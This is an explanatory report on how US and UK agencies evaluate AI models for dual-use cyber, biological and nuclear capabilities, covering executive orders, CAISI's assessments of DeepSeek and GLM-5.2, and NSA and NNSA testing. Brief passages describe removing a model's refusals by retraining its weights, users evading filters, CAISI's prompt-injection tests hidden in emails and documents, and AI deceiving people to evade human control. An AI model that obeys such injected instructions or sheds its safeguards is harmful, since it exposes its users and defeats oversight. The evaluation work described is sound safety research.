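# How governments test AI models for dual-use capabilities that threaten national security

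## Dual-use capability testing and who does it now

Dual-use capability testing measures what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do in fields where the same ability can be used for legitimate work or to seriously harm a country's security. Testers focus mostly on computer attacks and on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The United States and the United Kingdom each announced a government institute for this testing in November 2023. In both countries, the testing depends largely on voluntary cooperation from the companies that build the models.

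A dual-use capability can be used to protect people or to hurt them. Lock-picking is an everyday example, because locksmiths and burglars share the skill, and the skill alone doesn't show how it will be used. An AI model's ability to find flaws in software, plan a chemical synthesis or design a protein is dual-use in the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, compares advanced models with the sensors, lasers and avionics covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on the export of arms and dual-use goods. The comparison is limited because the maker of a laser knows its power from the design, whereas the developer of an AI model often learns what the model can do only by trying it.

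Arguments about testing often conflate four things: a capability, a model, an application and a harm. A capability is an ability, such as finding a flaw in a program's source code. A model is the trained mathematical object that has the ability, stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. An application is a product that somebody builds around a model, such as a code-checking service for a bank or a tool that searches hospital networks for a way in. The harm is what a person then does with the application, such as locking a hospital's records for ransom. American law-making has distinguished at least models from applications. Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023, defined an AI model as a component of an information system, and an AI system as any software, hardware or tool that runs wholly or partly on AI (Federal Register, 2023).

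Governments fear harmful applications, such as one that attacks hospitals, but for practical reasons they test the underlying models. One model can support thousands of applications, and the people who build dangerous ones do not register them for inspection. A developer's safeguards can also fail. Users find wordings that get past the filters, and anyone who holds the weights, whether through theft or because the developer published them, can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Biden's order accounted for this by counting a model as dual-use even if users received it with technical safeguards against the dangerous abilities. Testing before release also means that officials have one company to approach and one model to examine. However, testing a model gives no direct evidence on whether anyone will build a harmful application or succeed with it.

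### The five parts of a testing framework

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, rather than what it usually does or what its developer permits. An evaluation needs five parts for a government to act on it: a threat model, test tasks, a measurement, a threshold and an action.

A threat model is a stated account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. Suppose a criminal group with ordinary programming skills wants to extort money from hospitals. The group has to choose a program that many hospitals run, find an unrepaired flaw in it, write code to exploit the flaw, enter a network, spread from machine to machine and lock the records. Nobody in the group can find the flaw or write the exploit, so a capable model would help most with those two steps. A foreign intelligence service already employs people who find flaws, so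 it would gain mainly in speed and volume. Testers therefore have to choose an attacker before they can know which of these gains to look for.

Testers turn the steps of the threat model into tasks that an AI model can attempt. They might give the model the source code of forty real programs, each with a flaw the testers know about, and ask for an input that makes each program fail. A computer can check each answer by running the program on that input. But if the flaws have been public for years, the model may simply recall them from its training data. Testers therefore want a held-out test, whose questions they keep from developers and models so that neither can learn them in advance. For the later steps, entering a network and spreading through it, they use a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model attempts a multi-stage attack.

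A low score on a capability test can reflect a weak model or a careless test. Testers therefore use elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with tools, prompting, further training and computing time. A model given a debugger and a day of computing will find more software flaws than the same model given one written question. Testers also ask for a safeguards-off model, a version with its refusals and filters reduced or removed, because scores don't distinguish a refusal from a failure.

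A model's chance of success also depends on how many attempts it gets. If it succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. By this formula, a model that finds a given flaw in 5% of attempts has about a 92% chance of finding it at least once in fifty. The 92% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can easily check each result. Real attempts are rarely independent, and a model may fail fifty times for the same reason, so testers have to measure success over repeated attempts rather than calculate it from *p*.

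A score for the model alone still doesn't account for what people could already do without it. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the tools they already have. Suppose amateur programmers find two of twenty flaws with a search engine and free scanning software, and nine with the model's help. The uplift is seven flaws. If the free software had already found eight, the model would have the same score but add very little to the danger.

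A threshold is a level of measured capability that triggers a stated action. For the hospital example, it could be the point at which a model finds and exploits an unknown flaw in widely used software without expert help. It is better for testers and officials to set the level before they see the score, when nobody yet knows which company's model it will affect. The action might be a delay to the release, access for vetted defenders only, stricter filters, or a period in which software makers repair the flaws the model found. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in the Federal Register (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when a model's cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The model then becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may choose to give the government early access.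 "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time.

### Executive Order 14110 and the first institutes

The American government's first attempt at such a framework was Biden's order, signed on 30 October 2023. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and is useful across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform at a high level, or be easily modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyber attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control by deception.

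The definition depended on performance, which nobody can know before testing, so the order based the duty to report on computing power until the Secretary of Commerce worked out better technical conditions. The duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners also had to report computing clusters if the machines were in one data centre, were connected by fast enough links, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take a little under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

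Computing power is a useful threshold because a company can calculate it before training begins. But it measures what went into a model, and two models trained with the same amount of computing power can differ widely in what they can do. A small model with a dangerous specialty could stay below the computing threshold, and it would also have fallen outside the definition, which required at least tens of billions of parameters.

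Biden's order required companies above its computing thresholds to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries. They did not have to give officials a model to test or wait for permission before releasing one. Biden also ordered the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats, including those from capabilities that AI systems could be expected to gain soon. President Donald Trump rescinded the order, including its computing thresholds and reporting requirement, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

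The British and American AI safety institutes have both outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, though under new names. The British government announced its AI Safety Institute in the same week as the order and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute was set up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

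### The memorandum of October 2024

A year after his order, Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which divided testing among agencies by subject and classification. The institute at NIST would lead unclassified tests before release, covering cyber attacks, biology, chemical weapons and models' ability to act on their own. It had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models, if the companies cooperated, and it already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, FedScoop reported. The NSA had 120 days to develop classified tests of how much a model could speed up offensive cyber operations.

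A presidential directive assigned evaluations for nuclear and radiological risk to the Department of Energy, which acted mainly through its National Nuclear Security Administration. The department had to complete an initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. The evaluation covered the model as received and, where appropriate, a version with extra training or other changes that might raise its performance, a practice called elicitation.

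The memorandum was less definite about who would test for biological and chemical capabilities. It gave the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Energy and the institute 210 days to draw up a roadmap for future classified evaluations, and directed the Department of Energy to set up a pilot project for running them. Lawfare's summary, which says the memorandum gave both areas to the Department of Homeland Security, is firmer than the text. The planners also had to consider how to keep other parties from mistaking a test for weapons work, which is difficult when the test involves simulating a biological attack.

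Biden assigned the institute to coordinate this work. Other agencies had to send it their results within 30 days, and it would pass serious findings to the developer. It also had to report to the President each year, including on whether the testing methods were adequate. In November 2024 the institute formed a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Department of Defense, including the NSA; the Department of Energy, including ten national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health.

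### What remains in force

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces Biden's 2024 memorandum and "associated guidance". The new document is mainly about the government's own use of AI. It provides for an AI test range, if Congress funds it, and for standard test methods from the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence. Much of that testing concerns whether a system is reliable and secure enough for soldiers and analysts to depend on, whereas a dual-use test concerns what an attacker could do with it. Biden's memorandum kept the two separate and left reliability and security testing to the agencies that planned to use the system. The public text of NSPM-11 does not replace the old assignments for nuclear, chemical and biological tests, though the classified annex it provides for may do so.

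NIST has nevertheless continued this work. Its centre still leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, under voluntary agreements with developers, according to its current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks the centre focuses on, and includes the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies among its partners. The centre therefore keeps roughly the role Biden gave it, but without the presidential memorandum that required other agencies to share their results.

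The long new name follows from an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, executive agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", except in statutory documents, and they need not revise older documents. The new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, so the order does not change what anybody tests. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes that researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people at every mental task. The new term can therefore mislead, because an official "SI evaluation" may concern an ordinary model.

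Trump next announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, it will sit under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and report directly to the President and his chief of staff.

| Date | Change in the United States | Source |
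|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-establishes the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI | NIST |
| By May 2026 | The TRAINS taskforce grows to more than ten agencies | NIST |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with a classified cyber threshold and voluntary early access | Federal Register |
| 5 June 2026 | NSPM-11 replaces the memorandum of October 2024 | White House |
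| By July 2026 | The administration requires Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities | Congressional Research Service |
| 29 September 2026 | Technology companies sign the White House Accord, which provides for independent auditors | Hindustan Times |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump orders agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" | MeriTalk |
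| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Hindustan Times |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI takes the official name CAISSI | NIST |

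## The case for a civilian measurement agency

Supporters of a civilian measurement agency want the government's testing to be led by a technical body that measures AI models and publishes the results, but has no power to regulate companies and does not collect intelligence. In the United States, CAISI is the obvious candidate. OpenAI, one of its backers, called in June 2026 for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. The company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that CAISI could do sophisticated testing and already had relationships with the leading developers, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

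The argument begins with the difficulty of measuring what AI models can do. Two teams can test the same model and get different scores because they gave it different tools, instructions or computing time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the Chinese model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without the developer's prompt. NIST, CAISI's parent, deals with similar problems in other fields, for example by calibrating instruments and selling reference materials of known composition that laboratories use to check their own equipment. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, made the same case for AI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), calling "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential.

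Supporters also expect companies to be more open with a civilian measurement agency. A developer that hands over an unreleased model with its refusals switched off is exposing a trade secret and evidence of its product's dangers. It has less to fear if the recipient can't fine it, delay the product or use the model for espionage. Analysts quoted by the Wall Street Journal said companies may change their release plans if they expect security officials to judge a model risky and delay its release. This is a reasonable prediction, but there is little direct evidence for it.

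Publishing test results lets outsiders check and use them. A bank choosing a model can read the report, and a statistician can find a mistake in it. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars with dummies inside, share the data with the public and set national standards.

### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI can't order a company to submit a model, so testing starts with a voluntary agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then NIST had renegotiated the earlier agreements to match the Commerce Secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. The administration did not disclose the details, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how much notice a company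 must give or what happens if it withholds a model.

The company then gives CAISI access to the model, often before release and often with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI can test again after release. The agreements also allow work in classified settings, which testers need when a question would reveal a secret, such as a detail of weapon design.

CAISI relies on the TRAINS Taskforce, which it chairs, for specialist knowledge. The founding members included the NSA, the Energy Department's laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The members jointly develop tests, assess risks and conduct red-teaming exercises. NIST lists their subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure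 and conventional military capabilities. A civilian agency can therefore draw on weapons scientists without employing them, although it depends on other departments to lend them.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released, but few of these evaluations are public. NIST's list of the centre's publications up to that month includes two pre-release tests from before CAISI's 2025 name change, both run jointly with UK AISI. The model assessments listed after the name change are of Chinese models.

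### An example: DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, so CAISI did not need an agreement with DeepSeek. The testers ran the model on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's reported scores to check their setup.

They used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in five fields, including two held-out tests. The table compares DeepSeek's results with those of two American models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

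| Benchmark | Task | Held out? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | No | 32% (estimate) | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repair reported faults in real software | No | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a tool in another programming language | Yes | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Solve expert-level science problems | No | 74% | 72% | 79% |
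| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | No | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract reasoning puzzles | Yes | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Three mathematics competitions | Solve advanced school problems | No | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |

CAISI combined the scores with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations. It estimates the ability of every candidate and the difficulty of every question at the same time. If model *i* has ability *θᵢ* and task *j* has difficulty *δⱼ*, the probability that the model solves the task is

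*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)).

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting the five fields equally. The method also lets testers estimate missing results. DeepSeek's 32% on the hacking puzzles, for example, was estimated this way from a subset of the tasks.

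CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed more than nine times in ten.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading American models. The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI had committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reported, in DeepSeek's favour, that the model cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

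The held-out tests account for much of the disagreement. DeepSeek roughly matched Opus 4.6 on the public science tests and beat it in mathematics, but trailed it by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek may have been trained on public questions or similar ones. However, it also trailed by 14 points on the hacking puzzles, which are public, so it may instead be weaker at long practical tasks.

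The eight-month figure is limited evidence about dual-use capabilities. Only one of the nine benchmarks, the hacking puzzles, was designed to measure an attacker's skill, and it counted for one-fifth of the total. None tested weapons work. A model could be well behind in mathematics but much closer to the front in breaking into computers.

### What the GLM-5.2 assessment added

In July 2026 CAISI partly solved this problem by giving cyber capabilities a separate trend line. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai, was similar in overall ability to an American model from six months earlier, but its cyber ability matched that of Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. A single average would have hidden the smaller gap in cyber ability.

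CAISI also added a harder cyber test, ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 completed 21% of the possible attack steps, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The test is closer to a real attack than a hacking puzzle is, but the model does not have to find the flaw itself.

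The assessment also covered safeguards, meaning what the model refuses to do. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which stated no criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. CAISI measured whether those answers complied and how detailed they were, but not whether they were correct, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 would help anyone make a weapon.

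In another set of tests, CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked as an agent, a program that uses tools to carry out tasks, by hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. None of the 31 publicly known attacks succeeded, and GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks tailored to it. These results matter to a company that wants to use the model, but they offer less reassurance about a criminal who has downloaded it, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's refusals altogether.

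The appendix also shows that "safeguards off" can mean different things. For the capability tests, CAISI switched off the filters around the American models but left in place the refusals that developers had trained into the models. It did not test any model without its trained refusals, so the scores may be lower than those a determined attacker could achieve.

### The British comparison

UK AISI, the British government's main office for frontier AI, is CAISI's nearest foreign equivalent and also has no direct regulatory powers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times.

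Transformer puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. AP counts only the money from Congress, which it puts at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Both outlets' comparisons imply that UK AISI gets roughly $80–90 million a year. These figures come from journalists rather than official accounts.

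CAISI's limited budget also has to cover other work. The agency supplies tools and guidance to the General Services Administration, which runs a platform where federal agencies try out AI models, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* (2026). *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes another project, with the nonprofit OpenMined, on evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential.

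The British institute seems to get more public results from its larger budget. According to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported problems privately, so public credits are an imperfect measure of its work.

UK AISI is also close to the security services, which complicates the argument that companies prefer to share with a body separate from intelligence agencies. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. OpenAI and Anthropic have still let it test their models. Companies may care more about whether a tester can block their products than about its ties to the security services.

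### Political control of publication and staff

In June 2026 officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, according to the Wall Street Journal. Its unnamed sources said that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials, and that the White House had made CAISI take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, replied that the whole administration was working closely together, which neither confirms nor denies the report. If the account is right, officials could remove one of the main advantages of a civilian tester, its ability to publish assessments, by telling it to stop.

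Publication has resumed only in part. CAISI finished the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July 2026 and released it on 17 July, about five weeks after the reported halt. In August, members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped, and on 8 November AP still said the centre had stopped publishing its research. On 24 November the centre requested comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The guidance covers methods, so it does not replace the missing results on particular models.

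Developers continued to make claims that an independent tester could check. In August, Z.ai said that its next model, GLM-5.3, had outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). There was reason for caution because Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

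CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Fall replaced him that month and resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. The Commerce Department gave no reason for the resignation, but told CyberScoop that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as CAISI's acting head. In November the centre still had no permanent director. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

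Critics of that arrangement fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others told AP that being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Supporters of CAISI can point out that its technical work continued through the changes in leadership. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models, and it has kept experienced researchers such as Paul Christiano, who previously led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions.

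One proposed remedy is to put the centre's role into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would do so and raise its funding to $20 million. A separate draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. A law would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would protect publication only if it required the centre to publish.

Even a secure and well-funded centre might have little influence. When the administration restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the Commerce Department formally made the decision. The department's own CAISI seems to have done its testing only days earlier, and Transformer found little sign that the results affected the outcome. Supporters can reply that a measurement agency should inform decisions and leave others to make them, but that works only if the decision-makers read the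 measurements.

### Testing American models while promoting them

CAISI's official duties conflict. It evaluates American models for risks to national security, but it is also the industry's main point of contact in government. NIST also has it guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and help secure American dominance of international standards. These duties give it a reason to publicise the faults of foreign models and keep quiet about those of American ones.

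Its record since 2025 fits that concern. The centre has published assessments of several Chinese models, and some of the measurements concern competition more than danger. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers cost and adoption as well as security, and CAISI also measured how heavily another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, censored its answers in different languages. There is also an innocent explanation for the focus on Chinese models. Anyone may test an open-weight model and publish the results, whereas an American company that shares an unreleased model with the centre may expect discretion.

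Some details of the assessments make their scores somewhat easier to trust. CAISI chose its DeepSeek benchmarks in advance, and it reported where Chinese models were cheaper or more resistant to attack than their rivals. Other laboratories can repeat the public tests. The GLM-5.2 assessment also included scores for American models, such as Mythos Preview's 57% on ExploitBench, although only for comparison. The greater risk of bias is in the choice of which models to report on, and outsiders can't correct for that by repeating a test.

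Some critics object to government testing of any kind. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* argues that the market should produce standard tests, that compulsory testing before release would slow American developers, and that large companies could use the rules to hold back open-source competitors. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the White House on AI, has also warned that excessive testing could slow deployment. The objection about delay is weaker against CAISI's present system, which is voluntary. But the concern about competition remains despite OpenAI's support for the centre, because a large company can more easily afford testing than a small one.

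Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, Defense or State, because the Commerce Department's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with safety. Energy and Defense have more experience with national security, but moving CAISI to either would put civilian testers inside a department that also develops weapons.

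## The case for security agencies and classified tests

Supporters of security-agency testing want intelligence and weapons agencies to lead the government's tests and keep much of the work secret. They think a civilian laboratory lacks the classified knowledge that the most important tests depend on. In the United States, their main candidates are the NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

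Their argument starts with uplift, which is how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. To measure it, testers need to know what the attacker can already do. They can recruit amateurs and test them, but they can't do the same with foreign intelligence services. Suppose a model learns to break into a router that power companies use. This is an alarming advance if no foreign hacking team can do the same, but if one team has had a working attack for years, the model adds little to that team's abilities, though it could still help everyone else. An agency that spies on foreign hackers has the best chance of knowing which is true. General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, made this point when he announced the agency's AI security centre in 2023, listing "leveraging foreign intelligence insights" among its activities, according to The Record's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security,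 Nakasone says*.

This advantage is smaller when the threat is ordinary criminals, because private security companies also study their tools. Intelligence agencies can be wrong about their rivals, and outsiders can't check a secret baseline.

Supporters also argue that realistic tests would help attackers. The best way to learn whether a model could damage a water system is to let it attack an accurate copy, including flaws that engineers have not yet repaired. Anyone who obtained that test would have a list of the flaws and, in the answer key, working attacks. Detailed scores could also show criminals which attacks a commercial model can already carry out. Testers could use old, repaired flaws instead, but the test would no longer be held out.

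Finally, some test material is secret by law. The clearest example is nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear tests at the Department of Energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, which it calls Restricted Data, unless the government has declassified it. The government has long held that such information is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out from public sources. In 1979 it used this argument to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on the argument.

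The same rule makes it hard for a company to test its own model. Suppose the staff ask for the dimensions of a weapon component and the model gives a number. They can't tell whether the number is right, and a weapons designer who confirmed it would reveal a secret. The test therefore needs graders with security clearances and a classified answer key, and the score may also have to stay secret. In safety documents published in early 2025, OpenAI said that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data in its nuclear tests, and that it thought a thorough assessment would need the Energy Department's help.

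The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic on such tests. In November 2024 Axios reported that NNSA experts had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment since April to see whether the model would reveal dangerous nuclear information. They also planned to test its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

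In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had built a classifier, a program that sorts nuclear conversations into dangerous and harmless ones. The NNSA's experts drew up a list of warning signs that they could share with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic then tested the classifier on several hundred artificial prompts, to avoid giving the government its users' conversations. The classifier caught about 95% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, but in real use it flagged some harmless conversations about Middle East news.

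These results concern a safeguard. Anthropic did not publish what the NNSA had learned about the dual-use question of whether Claude could help somebody build a weapon, so the public has to trust the agency and the company on the main finding. Still, the project shows that weapons experts can turn some secret knowledge into a tool that a company can use without a clearance.

The case for secrecy is weaker for cyber attacks. Few people outside governments know how to design a nuclear weapon, whereas thousands of private researchers look for software flaws and often publish them. Defenders also need to know about a flaw before they can fix it.

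### Executive Order 14409, section 3

Trump nevertheless gave the NSA the main role in judging models' cyber capabilities when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave three officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for early access: the Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War (the administration's alternative title for the Secretary of Defense), acting through the NSA's director; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the director of NIST.

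Clause (a) requires the departments to develop a classified benchmarking process for assessing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, other defence officials. NIST is not among those consulted, so the government's measurement specialists have a say in designing the process but no guaranteed say in the determination. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own model's result.

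The threshold depends on cyber capabilities alone. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not become a covered frontier model. The order would give its developer no special channel for offering the government early access, so testers would have to get the model another way, such as through CAISI's voluntary agreements.

Under the framework described in clause (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk that an insider might leak or steal the model.

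Trusted partners are organisations that receive a model early to strengthen their defences. Anthropic had already tried this with Claude Mythos, which could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The company delayed publication and gave a preview to 150 organisations involved in cyber defence, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Trump's order has a similar purpose. Section 2 directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also orders the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

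Under the order, the 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as ending at public release. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then gave partners another 30, the public would wait 60 days. If the developer instead released the model to partners and the public at the same time, the partners would get no head start.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it, and told reporters he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead. White House adviser David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases. That leaves open whether 30 days is enough for testers.

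Under clause (c), section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence, permit or approval before a company develops or releases a model. The clause does not limit the government's powers under other laws.

### The August 2026 framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but has not published it. The official who confirmed that it was finished gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not say who had seen it or when companies would use it.

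Some details came from companies and unnamed officials. tportal's Croatian article *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Officials planned to share the criteria for covered models, and the method of assessing them, only with developers and researchers who needed them. One official added that the government would not necessarily publish a document just because it was unclassified.

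On 4 August, hours before officials briefed the industry, people familiar with the plans told Semafor that those three companies and Meta had yet to see the framework's details. Both accounts could be true if the companies had seen a draft but not the final text. The framework would probably resemble evaluations already under way, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. A company that officials had not briefed could find it hard to decide whether to join a scheme it had never read.

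The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, as CBS News (2026) reported, so outsiders could not read its terms for participating companies.

The White House has also told leading developers that the programme excludes open-weight models, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). The NSA can test such a model on the day of its release, but by then anyone can download it. The exclusion therefore leaves the government without early warning about the models that developers are least able to withdraw.

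### The NSA's search for access

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August at an event in Bethesda, Maryland, that the agency wants "access to all the models". He did not name the companies in the talks or confirm that any had given the agency an unreleased model. He also left it unclear whether the voluntary scheme was fully running or companies had begun to use it.

The form of access affects what the NSA can test. ExecutiveGov lists access through a service hosted by the company, a copy of the model in an environment the government controls, and use of a model to test the security of classified networks. A company could see prompts sent to its ordinary servers, so the NSA could not safely use those servers for classified questions. The agency would need a protected environment, and the company would have to trust it with a copy of the model, the company's most valuable product.

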